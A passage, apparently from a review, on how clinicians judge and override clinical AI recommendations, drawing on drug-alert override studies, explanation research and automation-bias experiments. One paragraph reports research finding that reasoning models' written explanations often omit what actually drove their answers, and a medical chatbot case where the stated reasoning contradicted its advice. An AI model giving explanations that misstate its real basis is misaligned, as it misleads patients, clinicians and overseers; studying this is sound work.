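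The difficulty is that doctors learned to judge what is reasonable from the practice that the oracle is supposed to improve on. If they accept only advice that looks sensible to them, they will reject some of its best ideas. That can still be worthwhile. Of the 100 departures in the earlier example, 60 were right and 40 wrong. Suppose that 20 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones look strange to the doctor. If a wrong departure does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the results compared with always keeping to the guideline are:

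| Policy | Right departures followed | Wrong departures followed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every departure | 60 | 40 | 60 − 80 = −20 |
| Reject the strange-looking ones | 40 | 10 | 40 − 20 = +20 |

The doctor loses 20 good recommendations but still does better overall. If half of the right departures and half of the wrong ones had looked strange, she would have rejected 30 right and 20 wrong, for a net loss of 10. Strangeness is a useful warning only where wrong advice looks strange more often than right advice does. That is likely when the tool recommends giving a bleeding patient a drug that causes bleeding, but much less likely when it recommends a balance of fluid and vasopressor, which doctors disagree about.

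Experiments cannot easily test whether doctors can recognise superior advice. Festor and colleagues wrote the simulated tool's recommendations themselves and defined the unsafe ones as extreme under- or overdoses, which intensive-care specialists agreed were inappropriate. They concede that sepsis treatment has no agreed right answer. Sivaraman and colleagues relied on a panel of five experts. In either study, an unconventional but better dose could have counted as wrong.

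If a randomised trial showed that patients did better with the tool than with standard care, doctors would have good reason to follow the tool by default when it departs from a guideline, as they prescribe drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands. The trial would not identify the patients for whom the advice is worse, so doctors would still need to watch for specific dangers.

### What an explanation can settle

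An obvious response to the oracle problem is to have the tool provide an explanation with its output. Amann and colleagues argue that explanations can resolve a disagreement between doctor and tool, mostly when the error is systematic. They describe a model that appeared to identify high-risk patients from chest X-rays at Mount Sinai hospital in New York, but had learned to recognise which X-ray machine was used. The hospital used one particular machine for intensive-care patients. An explanation that revealed this would give a doctor a decisive reason to ignore the model.

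A reassuring explanation is weak evidence that the tool is right. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) point out that methods for explaining a model after the fact can give convincing justifications for incorrect predictions. They showed 14 Australian intensive-care clinicians a tool that predicted deterioration, with explanations from two such methods. For one patient, the first method's main factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, while none of the second method's three main factors matched it. The clinicians were mostly untroubled by such differences as long as the prediction was accurate. Every prediction in these scenarios was accurate, so the study can't show how they would have reacted to a persuasive explanation of a wrong one. A doctor at the bedside doesn't yet know whether the tool is right when it departs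 from a guideline without explanation.

Explanations may also have little effect on what doctors do. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a 2023 experiment with the AI Clinician, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for past patients. The tool's suggestions shifted their prescriptions, but adding a simple explanation did not increase the effect. Festor and colleagues tracked doctors' eye movements and found that doctors looked at the explanations no more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

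Language models can write a reason for almost any answer, but that reason may not be what produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. The questions came from general academic tests, and newer models have since replaced both of these. But the 2026 test of ChatGPT Health found a related problem in a medical case, where the model's explanation listed signs of respiratory failure but its advice was to wait.

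Clinicians may also supply the missing reason themselves. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, one physician was surprised when the tool favoured stopping both fluid and vasopressors. The physician then worked out that a sedative might be lowering the patient's blood pressure, and decided to give some fluid but stop treatment if the patient improved. Other physicians followed surprising plans after coming up with new justifications for them. These justifications may be good, but doctors shouldn't assume that the tool's recommendation was based on them.

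A likelihood ratio measures how much an explanation should count. In the example, the odds that a departure is right are 60 to 40 before anyone reads the explanation.

| What the doctor finds | Among right departures | Among wrong departures | Likelihood ratio | Chance the departure is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible reason | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 63% |
| An implausible reason | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 43% |
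| A reason that she checks and confirms | 50% | 10% | 5 | 88% |

(The percentages are invented, and the third row is a subset of the first.) With a threshold of 67%, a confirmed reason is enough to justify following the tool, but a merely plausible one is not. The doctor might confirm a reason by looking up a recent trial and finding that it covers her patient, or by verifying a drug allergy in the chart. She can then defend the departure without relying on the tool. Whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation also matters under US device rules. If the explanation consists only of the model's own estimates, such as how much higher the *Q* of its chosen dose is, the doctor has nothing to check, and any hidden differences between patients that distorted the estimates also distorted the explanation.

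### Confirming the guideline or flagging the conflict

Many clinicians don't want unconventional advice when a good guideline exists. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* drew on visits to six intensive-care teams and sessions with 25 physicians. For decisions that guidelines settle, such as starting antibiotics at the first suspicion of sepsis, participants wanted the tool to confirm what they were doing. They were more open to new information later in a patient's stay, for example about when to withdraw treatments. One doctor called a specialised unit "an evidence-free zone". In such cases, participants preferred figures on what had happened to similar patients over a recommendation alone.

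This preference fits the first of the five steps, since a departure is least likely to be right where the guideline is strongest. But a tool's agreement with a guideline has limited value, because a tool trained on the decisions of doctors who followed that guideline will tend to match it whether or not it suits the patient.

Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026) propose building a preference for protocols into the software in *CURE-AI*, a conceptual framework for how a tool should handle uncertainty. One of its rules applies when the tool's recommendation conflicts with a mandatory hospital protocol. If the risk exceeds a threshold set by the hospital, the software alerts a supervisor, and a human decides whether to depart from the protocol. Otherwise, the software suppresses the recommendation. In their invented example, a tool calculates a standard insulin dose for a patient whose kidneys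 are failing. It detects a conflict with the hospital's kidney protocol, warns the doctor and proposes a dose that complies.

The rule's text describes the risk to the patient of following the protocol, but its formula uses the risk of the tool's recommendation. Suppose the protocol carries an 8% risk of serious harm for a patient, the tool's alternative carries 1%, and the threshold is 5%. The software would alert the supervisor under the text's version, but under the formula it would hide the safer option because that option's risk is below the threshold. A hospital would have to correct this before using the rule. Zikos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework in practice.

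Some have suggested judging a rule that suppresses the tool's unexplained departures from a guideline partly by whether it reduces protocol violations. That measure would count a justified departure as a failure. Suppression also prevents anyone from learning how good the tool's departures are. A hospital that adopts such a rule could log the suppressed recommendations and have specialists compare them with what happened to the patients. This review would have the same weaknesses as other studies of past records, but it could identify departures worth testing in a trial.

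## How the five triggers compare with older override practice

Clinicians gave reasons for overriding software long before AI tools arrived. Drug-alert systems have offered lists of override reasons for more than twenty years, bedside rules explicitly exclude some patients, and some quality programmes let doctors record why a patient should not get a recommended treatment. The five triggers are also named reasons, so this older experience is relevant to whether naming a reason improves overrides or only their documentation.

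### How often clinicians override drug alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, 2022) found override rates of 55% to 98% for drug interaction alerts across 34 studies. The rates probably vary partly because researchers defined overrides differently and software displayed alerts differently. Doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023). In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell,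 Garfield and colleagues, 2018), researchers watched prescribers on three English cardiology wards override 69% of 199 alerts.

Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, studied three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital to see whether clinicians were right to override them. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate, but this share varied widely by type of alert.

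| Alert | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| The patient already has this drug or a similar one | 98% |
| The patient has a recorded allergy | 96.5% |
| The hospital prefers another drug | 82.5% |
| Two drugs interact | 62% |
| The drug is unsuitable at the patient's age | 26.4% |
| The drug is unsuitable for the patient's kidney function | 2.2% |

Overrides of allergy alerts may have been appropriate more often than overrides of kidney alerts even if clinicians took no more care with them. If most alerts of one kind are irrelevant, most overrides of them will be appropriate however little thought goes into them. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, only 28 of 382 reviewed alerts were clinically relevant, so a doctor who overrode all of them unread would have been right 93% of the time. So few were relevant partly because the researchers had picked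 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

AHRQ's summary of the Nanji study warns that the hospital used an older, home-built system, so the results may not apply to more common ones. The hospital later switched to a commercial system, losing its tailored kidney alerts and gaining many trivial ones. In figures that Poly and colleagues collected from its intensive-care units, reviewers approved 27% of kidney-alert overrides in 2009–2011 and 87.5% in 2016–2017. The rise is a poor measure of clinicians' judgment, because the alerts had become easier to dismiss correctly. EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* reports that users of the new system overrode every kidney alert in one study.

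### How reviewers judge an override

Most of these studies used a similar method. A group of doctors, pharmacists and sometimes nurses used guidelines and earlier research to write criteria for each type of alert. Two reviewers then applied the criteria to patients' charts and settled any disagreements by discussion or with a third reviewer.

*Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (Rehr, Wong and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of inappropriate overrides. One was overriding an allergy alert when the patient had a true immune reaction on record, had not tolerated the drug since, and was not undergoing desensitisation. Another was overriding a kidney alert when the patient's kidneys were impaired and nobody had adjusted the dose.

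Reviewers can approve an override even if the clinician dismissed the alert without thinking, and they can reject one if nobody recorded the clinician's good reason. An appropriate override in this sense is therefore not quite the same as a justified one. Rehr and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have known everything the prescriber considered.

Reviewers within the same study agreed closely, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97, but this shows only that they applied their own criteria consistently. In one study of outpatient alerts from 2009 to 2011, included in the review by Poly and colleagues, reviewers approved 12% of interaction overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) covered the same three years in primary care and shared some researchers with that study, but its reviewers approved 68.2% of 496 interaction overrides. The two studies sampled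 alerts differently, so the criteria may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results differ too much to support a single figure for how often clinicians override interaction alerts correctly.

Poly and colleagues' range for interaction alerts, 0% to 95%, is also unreliable at both ends. Their table contains no appropriateness figure above 84% for these alerts, and the 95% looks like an override rate entered in the wrong column. The 0% comes from 15 overrides in the study by Rehr and colleagues, all by clinicians who had chosen the reason "Inaccurate warning". Most of the drug pairs could disturb the heart's rhythm. The reviewers counted an override as inappropriate if the interaction put the patient at any risk, however rare the harm. A doctor who monitored the patient's heart closely may have made a sound decision but given the wrong reason.

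Some evidence links the reviewers' judgments to harm. Five of the 23 studies looked for injuries caused by drugs, and all five found more after inappropriate overrides. Villa Zapata and colleagues cite a study in which the injury rates were 9.4% after inappropriate overrides and 4.3% after appropriate ones. These findings support the reviewers' criteria, but they don't show that accepting the alerts would have prevented the extra injuries, because the criteria select patients already at higher risk.

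### What reason codes record

A reason code is the explanation a clinician picks from a list or types when overriding an alert. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) collected these codes from ten American health organisations. In 2016, clinicians there overrode 91% of 3.1 million interaction alerts and gave a coded reason for 71% of the overrides.

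The ten sites offered 177 different override reasons in total, and the number per site ranged from 3 to 100. Wright and colleagues sorted the reasons into 12 categories, three of which accounted for 78% of the answers.

| Category | Share of recorded reasons | Sites offering it |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 40% | 5 |
| Not clinically significant | 20% | 9 |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 18% | 9 |
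| Patient tolerated the drugs before | 6% | 5 |
| Reason unrelated to drug interactions | 4% | 7 |
| Order is urgent | 0.3% | 4 |
| Error in data | 0.1% | 2 |

Nearly 85,000 of the reasons given could not have explained overriding an interaction alert. They included "Patient is NOT pregnant" and "Patient does not have stated allergy", which were available because many sites used one list for every kind of alert. Wright and colleagues note that users may pick a reason at random when the list is too long. The real error rate is probably higher than 4%, since a relevant reason chosen carelessly looks the same as an honest one.

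Another weakness of "will monitor" is that, at nearly all the sites, choosing it did not order a blood test or heart tracing. The doctor had to remember to order these separately.

A rarely used, more specific override code might be more trustworthy. Rehr and colleagues tested this with "Inaccurate warning", which clinicians chose for only 268 of 26,501 overrides in six intensive-care units. Only 22 of 493 prescribers ever used it, and even the most frequent users mostly gave other reasons, so they seem to have picked it deliberately. For allergy alerts, 40 of the 48 overrides with this code (83%) were appropriate. In another study of the same units at about the same time, included in Poly and colleagues' review, reviewers judged 83.4% of allergy overrides appropriate, whatever reason the clinician gave. The two studies selected alerts differently, but comparing them gives no evidence that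 clinicians who called an allergy warning inaccurate were right more often than those who didn't.

Making clinicians give a reason for overriding an alert has a mixed record. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on alternatives to the standard pop-up alert. Requiring a reason was one of the most common alternatives, but the only one that appeared to increase alert acceptance was sending different alerts to pharmacists and prescribers.

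A randomised trial by Meeker and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2016) had a better result. When primary care clinicians prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection that didn't call for one, the software prompted them to type a justification, which colleagues could then read in the patient's record. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% over 18 months, compared with a fall from 24.1% to 13.1% in control practices. The likely reason for the better result is that, unlike clinicians who click "Will monitor", these clinicians had to write their own reason and expected someone to read it.

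### Alert fatigue

Researchers usually blame careless overrides on alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss alerts because there are too many or because too few matter. The idea is plausible, but few researchers have defined it well enough to measure. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with an operational definition (a stated test for whether fatigue was present), which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Most of the others reported measures such as the number of alerts or the override rate, and only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate.

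An override rate can't identify a fatigued clinician. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 alerts, of which 10 are relevant. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Careful doctor | Fatigued doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alerts overridden | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Relevant alerts overridden | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Overrides that were appropriate | 100% | 90% |
| Alerts answered appropriately | 100% | 82% |

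The fatigued doctor misses nine of the ten warnings that matter, and a reviewer who samples her overrides will still approve 90% of them.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This measure is better than an override rate because it distinguishes a doctor who has become worse at judging interactions from one who was always poor at it. In this example, however, appropriate responses fall only from 100% to 82%, because most of the alerts are irrelevant. Among relevant alerts, they fall from 100% to 10%, so hospitals should track responses to relevant alerts separately.

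Ray and colleagues also argue that fatigue should lead clinicians to dismiss all types of alert at similar rates. At the hospital that Nanji and colleagues studied, clinicians overrode 81.9% of allergy alerts and 68.2% of interaction alerts, but their interaction overrides were wrong more often. This pattern suggests misjudgment or poor design at least as much as fatigue. So showing fewer alerts may do little good, and explaining how severe the interaction is might do more.

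### Bedside rules with written exceptions

Some bedside rules include instructions on when clinicians should not rely on them. Doctors use the Ottawa ankle rules, which Ian Stiell and colleagues introduced in 1992, to decide which injured ankles need an X-ray. A patient with pain around the ankle needs one only if pressing the back edge or tip of either ankle bone hurts, or if the patient could not take four steps both just after the injury and in the emergency department.

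The original research left out children, pregnant women and people whose injury was more than ten days old. The instructions also tell doctors to rely on their own judgment over the rule if the patient is drunk or uncooperative, has another painful injury or has reduced feeling in the legs, or if swelling prevents them from feeling the bone. Each of these exceptions undermines something the rule depends on. For example, a patient with numb legs may not report tenderness over a fracture, so a negative result means little. A colleague can check whether an exception applies, and the doctor can infer from it which way the rule is likely to be wrong.

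Within those limits the rules are very good at excluding fractures. A 2003 *BMJ* review by Bachmann and colleagues found a likelihood ratio of about 0.08 for a negative result. If 15% of injured ankles are broken, a negative result lowers the odds of a fracture from 0.176 to 0.014, a probability of 1.4%. A doctor who orders an X-ray anyway needs a specific worry to justify it, though the only harm if the doctor is wrong is an unnecessary X-ray.

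Decision rules don't always do better than unaided judgment. Bandiera and colleagues (2003) asked Canadian emergency physicians to estimate the chance of a neck injury in 6,265 patients, 64 of whom had an important one. If the physicians had scanned everyone whose risk they put above zero, they would have caught 59 of the injuries (92.2%). The Canadian C-Spine Rule would have caught all 64 but sent about 600 more uninjured people for imaging. For ankles, Glas and colleagues (2002) found that Dutch doctors who recorded their findings on a structured form missed slightly more fractures than the Ottawa rules but would have ordered far fewer needless X-rays.

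Schriger, Elder and Cooper (2017) summarized their survey of emergency medicine in its title, *Structured Clinical Decision Aids Are Seldom Compared With Subjective Physician Judgment, and Are Seldom Superior*. Their conclusion is in tension with Meehl's finding that formulas usually match or beat clinicians. One explanation is that many bedside rules are deliberately cautious, so they miss fewer cases but offset that gain with more false alarms. These comparisons don't test the written exceptions, because they compare rules with judgment across all patients, not just those for whom judgment is meant to prevail.

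### Exceptions that colleagues review

The strongest older evidence for named reasons comes from quality measures, which count how many eligible patients receive a recommended treatment. In *Frequency of Inappropriate Medical Exceptions to Quality Measures* (2010), Persell and colleagues studied a large internal medicine practice whose software let doctors record a medical reason for excluding a patient from the count. A panel of fellow doctors then reviewed the reasons.

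Over seven months, doctors recorded 650 exceptions, 36 of which contained no medical reason. Of the other 614, the panel judged 93.6% appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain. The inappropriate ones clustered in diabetes, where they made up 10.8% of exceptions, compared with 0.6% for preventive services. After the panel told the doctors about the 19 inappropriate exceptions, treatment changed in 8 cases.

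This is much better than most results for drug alerts, but the study lacked a comparison group that gave no reasons. The doctors also had no money at stake, and a bonus for good scores might have tempted some to record convenient exceptions. Each case took under five minutes to review, but the panel had to review about 77 cases for every change in care.

Together with the antibiotic trial, the study suggests that giving a reason for an override helps when the reason is specific to the patient and a colleague will read it. When clinicians pick from a menu that nobody audits, their choices mainly show how they got past the alert.

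### The triggers and their predecessors

| Trigger | Older counterpart | What is new with AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| The examination contradicts the tool | A doctor X-rays a suspicious ankle although the Ottawa rules don't call for it | The tool may already have taken the finding from the notes |
| The patient differs from those the tool was built on | Written exclusions, such as childhood; the code "Does not apply to patient" | Developers may not have stated the limits |
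| Following the tool would delay urgent treatment | Codes such as "The drug is needed urgently" | A low-urgency rating can delay care with no alert to override |
| The tool has wrong or missing data | The code "Error in data" | The tool may use many inputs, including free text, without showing which |
| The tool departs from a guideline without a reason | No close match; in an exception to a quality measure, the doctor departs and gives the reason | The clinician may have no reason to check |

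Four of the five triggers therefore have clear precedents. The urgency and data codes account for very few recorded reasons, partly because only four sites' menus included the urgency code and only two included the data code. Clinicians at other sites presumably recorded the same problems as "Not clinically significant" or left the reason blank.

The most common reasons for overrides in older practice match none of the five triggers. A doctor who answers "Will monitor" or "Benefit outweighs risk" usually accepts that the warning is correct but thinks the patient should have the drug anyway. Those two categories make up 58% of the reasons that Wright and colleagues collected. Apart from the trigger about delay, the triggers mostly cover cases where the tool may be wrong, whereas clinicians who override drug alerts more often accept the warning and judge the risk worth taking.

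The larger difference is that a reviewer can read a drug rule but may not be able to see how a trained model reached its output. Rehr and colleagues describe a warning against the heart-rhythm drug amiodarone, which contains iodine, for a patient whose record listed an iodine allergy. The patient had actually reacted to seafood. A reviewer could trace the false alarm to one allergy entry and explain exactly why the override was right. When a model's output can't be traced this way, the reviewer can still check the patient's data but can't be sure which items affected the output, so the older method of judging overrides doesn't fully transfer.

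### A taxonomy based on the source of disagreement

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts overrides by why the clinician and the AI disagree. Its examples come from chronic care, and most involve a primary care AI that recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure.

| Category | Source of the disagreement | Example | Closest trigger |
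|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something about the patient that the AI doesn't | The patient admits to not taking a medicine | Examination; wrong or missing data |
| Judgment | Both have the same information but reach different conclusions | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because of high potassium | Partly the unfamiliar patient and the guideline |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but lacks time, staff or equipment | No time to counsel the patient until next week | None |
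| Protocol | A local rule takes precedence | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Partly the guideline |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act | A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug refers the patient | None |

None of the five triggers covers overrides made for workflow or capability reasons. The triggers also exclude most protocol overrides, because a clinic's approval rule may be unrelated to whether the advice follows a national guideline.

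These omissions are defensible if the triggers are only meant to identify doubtful recommendations, since the advice may be sound in all three categories. But clinicians still have to decide what to do. A nurse practitioner who has never prescribed the recommended drug may be right to refer the patient instead if a cardiologist is available this week. If the wait is four months, asking a colleague to supervise the first prescription is probably better. Inexperience with the drug is the reason for the override in both cases, but the override looks justified only when the wait is short.

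Singh and colleagues work for the company Altitude and developed the framework while running an AI system under contracts that pay for patients' outcomes. They report no validation yet but say it is under way. They also concede that nobody observes an override's category directly, so software would have to infer it from patterns in clinicians' behaviour. It would be hard to tell from a referral alone whether a nurse practitioner lacked confidence or knew something about the patient.

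### How a tool can learn from overrides

Override records can reveal simple ways to improve a tool. In the intensive-care units that Rehr and colleagues studied, appropriate overrides showed that the software ignored dialysis when it checked doses, and that many patients had since tolerated drugs to which they were supposedly allergic. Developers can make the software account for dialysis, and clinicians can correct the allergy entries. But after overriding 48 allergy alerts as inaccurate, the clinicians corrected only one entry.

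Override frequency alone is a bad guide to which alerts a hospital should remove. In the outpatient study cited earlier, clinicians overrode 78% of kidney alerts and 28.6% of duplicate-drug alerts. Reviewers approved only 12% of the kidney overrides but 82% of the duplicate-drug ones. A hospital that switched off the most frequently overridden alerts first would have removed the kidney alerts, which patients needed, well before the duplicate-drug alerts.

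Software that learns automatically could make the same mistake on a larger scale. Singh and colleagues propose treating each override as a preference, much as developers train chatbots on people's choices between two answers. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians reject the heart failure drug because they have never prescribed it, while the 15 who know it well accept. A system that counts votes will conclude that the recommendation is poor and stop making it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias, and try to prevent it by giving more weight to capable clinicians:

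$$\text{weight} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \kappa$$

Here κ is the clinician's estimated capability with this kind of treatment, from 0 to 1, and the developers choose the two β values. Whether the correction works depends on those values. Suppose κ is 0.2 for the 35 rejections and 0.9 for the 15 acceptances. If both β values are 1, the rejections have a total weight of 35 × 1.2 = 42 and the acceptances 15 × 1.9 = 28.5, so the software still drops a good recommendation. The acceptances outweigh the rejections only if β₁ is more than about three times β₀.

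Estimating capability is also partly circular, because the software rates clinicians as capable when their decisions match its current estimate of the right decision. If it is first trained on the 35, it may rate the other 15 as the incapable ones. Singh and colleagues recognise this and would check the finished model against patients' outcomes. That check needs careful statistics, because patients whose clinicians refuse a treatment may differ from those whose clinicians accept it.

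Experts can also make the same mistake as one another. In the judgment example, the experienced doctor rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6, which is high. But high potassium isn't a standard reason to withhold an SGLT2 inhibitor, and trials suggest these drugs slightly reduce the risk of it. The doctor may have been thinking of other heart failure drugs that do raise potassium. Under the proposed scheme, this override would count heavily because it came from an expert, and the software could learn to deny the drug to patients who would benefit.

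Once a tool stops making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept it, so the override records won't show that dropping it was a mistake. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally bringing back suppressed recommendations on test cases and comparing the tool's advice with guidelines. Specific written reasons also help, because a pharmacist can check and correct a claim like "Potassium 5.6, so drug unsafe" before the software learns from it. "Not clinically significant" is too vague to check.

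## Whether clinicians override the right recommendations

Override records show what clinicians did, but reviewers have to judge afterwards whether the tool was right. In an experiment, researchers can decide beforehand which recommendations will be wrong, then count how often clinicians accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. Both counts matter for the five triggers, because the triggers only help if clinicians notice them in the right cases.

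### Accepting wrong advice

A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found strong evidence of automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly produced by a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly and the very experienced ones 45.5%.

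In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased tool. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged why patients in written cases had acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some clinicians saw predictions from an ordinary AI model, and others from one with a built-in bias, such as rating pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray behind each prediction, so an attentive clinician could in principle see that the biased model relied on the wrong part of the image.

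| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. A biased model lowered accuracy about four times as much as an ordinary one raised it. On these figures, a hospital that used such models without explanations would lose accuracy overall if more than about one in five were biased this badly.

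Explanations can even make decisions worse. In an experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations improved the students' accuracy when the algorithm was right and reduced it when the algorithm was wrong, as one would expect if explanations make any advice more persuasive, whatever its quality.

### Wrong advice from language models

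Language models explain their answers by default, and a trial in Pakistan tested how physicians respond when a fluent answer is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

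| Group | Diagnostic reasoning score | First-choice diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations without errors | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| Errors in three of six cases | 73.3% | 76.1% |
| Difference after adjustment | −14.0 points | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered performance by about 28 points on each case that had one.

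The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without AI, so the 28-point difference combines two effects. Some physicians probably abandoned a correct diagnosis, while others would have missed it without AI and only lacked the help of right advice. Only the first group shows automation bias. The mammography experiment combines the same two effects.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with and without an AI assistant's suggestions, which helps separate errors caused by the assistant from those doctors would have made anyway. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. The assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only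 some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't.

So well over half of what looks like blind acceptance in this study may have been doctors and software falling for the same misleading symptoms. The remaining 17 points could be automation bias, or chance, since the difference was not statistically significant. Overall the assistant still helped. The correct diagnosis appeared among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. (One of the study's authors works for the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors without it could not look anything up, as they could in a real clinic.)

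Evidence from ordinary practice is scarce but more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. Software could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't, and the two groups did not differ significantly in their diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The researchers overstate this result when they call it compelling evidence against direct adoption. If the chatbot usually agreed with what the doctor would have written, copying would barely change the notes, and a few accepted errors would not show up in the averages.

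### When patients' recoveries contradict the tool

A clinician who misses an error at first might still notice it from patients' outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to treat each one with an invented drug. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the rest as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

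The patients' labels had no bearing on their recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered either way. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | First experiment (105 physicians) | Second experiment (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
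| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians trusted the labels in both experiments, and they rated a useless drug almost as highly as one that worked.

The physicians' own treatment choices helped to hide the AI's error. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to more of the patients labeled "highly sensitive", so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the others. Anyone comparing these overall rates would have concluded that the AI was right. The error was visible only among treated patients, 70% of whom recovered whatever their label.

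The physicians had some excuse for believing the labels. A typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 points between the groups' recovery rates, or hide a real one. A physician who began with reasonable trust in the AI had no strong reason to give it up. Belief in the useless drug is harder to excuse. The average physician in the second experiment treated about 34 patients and left 26 untreated, enough to show that a benefit of 50 or 60 points was very unlikely.

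Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial and that they did not tell participants whether anyone had validated the AI. Real doctors also know more about their patients than a label. But the experiment was easier than practice in one respect, because participants saw every result immediately and in full. A doctor who sends patients home may never find out which of them recovered. It is therefore hard for individual clinicians to discover that a tool is systematically wrong, and a hospital that compares outcomes across hundreds of patients has a much better chance.

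### Stopping dangerous doses

Doctors did much better in the intensive-care simulation by Festor and colleagues, where the wrong recommendations were extreme doses. Each of 38 physicians saw six simulated sepsis patients in a room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. They chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their doses. The researchers also asked the physicians whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

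The physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The study's abstract reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes physicians who only asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Physicians also asked for a senior opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations. If those requests counted as rejections too, the figure for safe advice would be between 36% and 65% instead of 29%.

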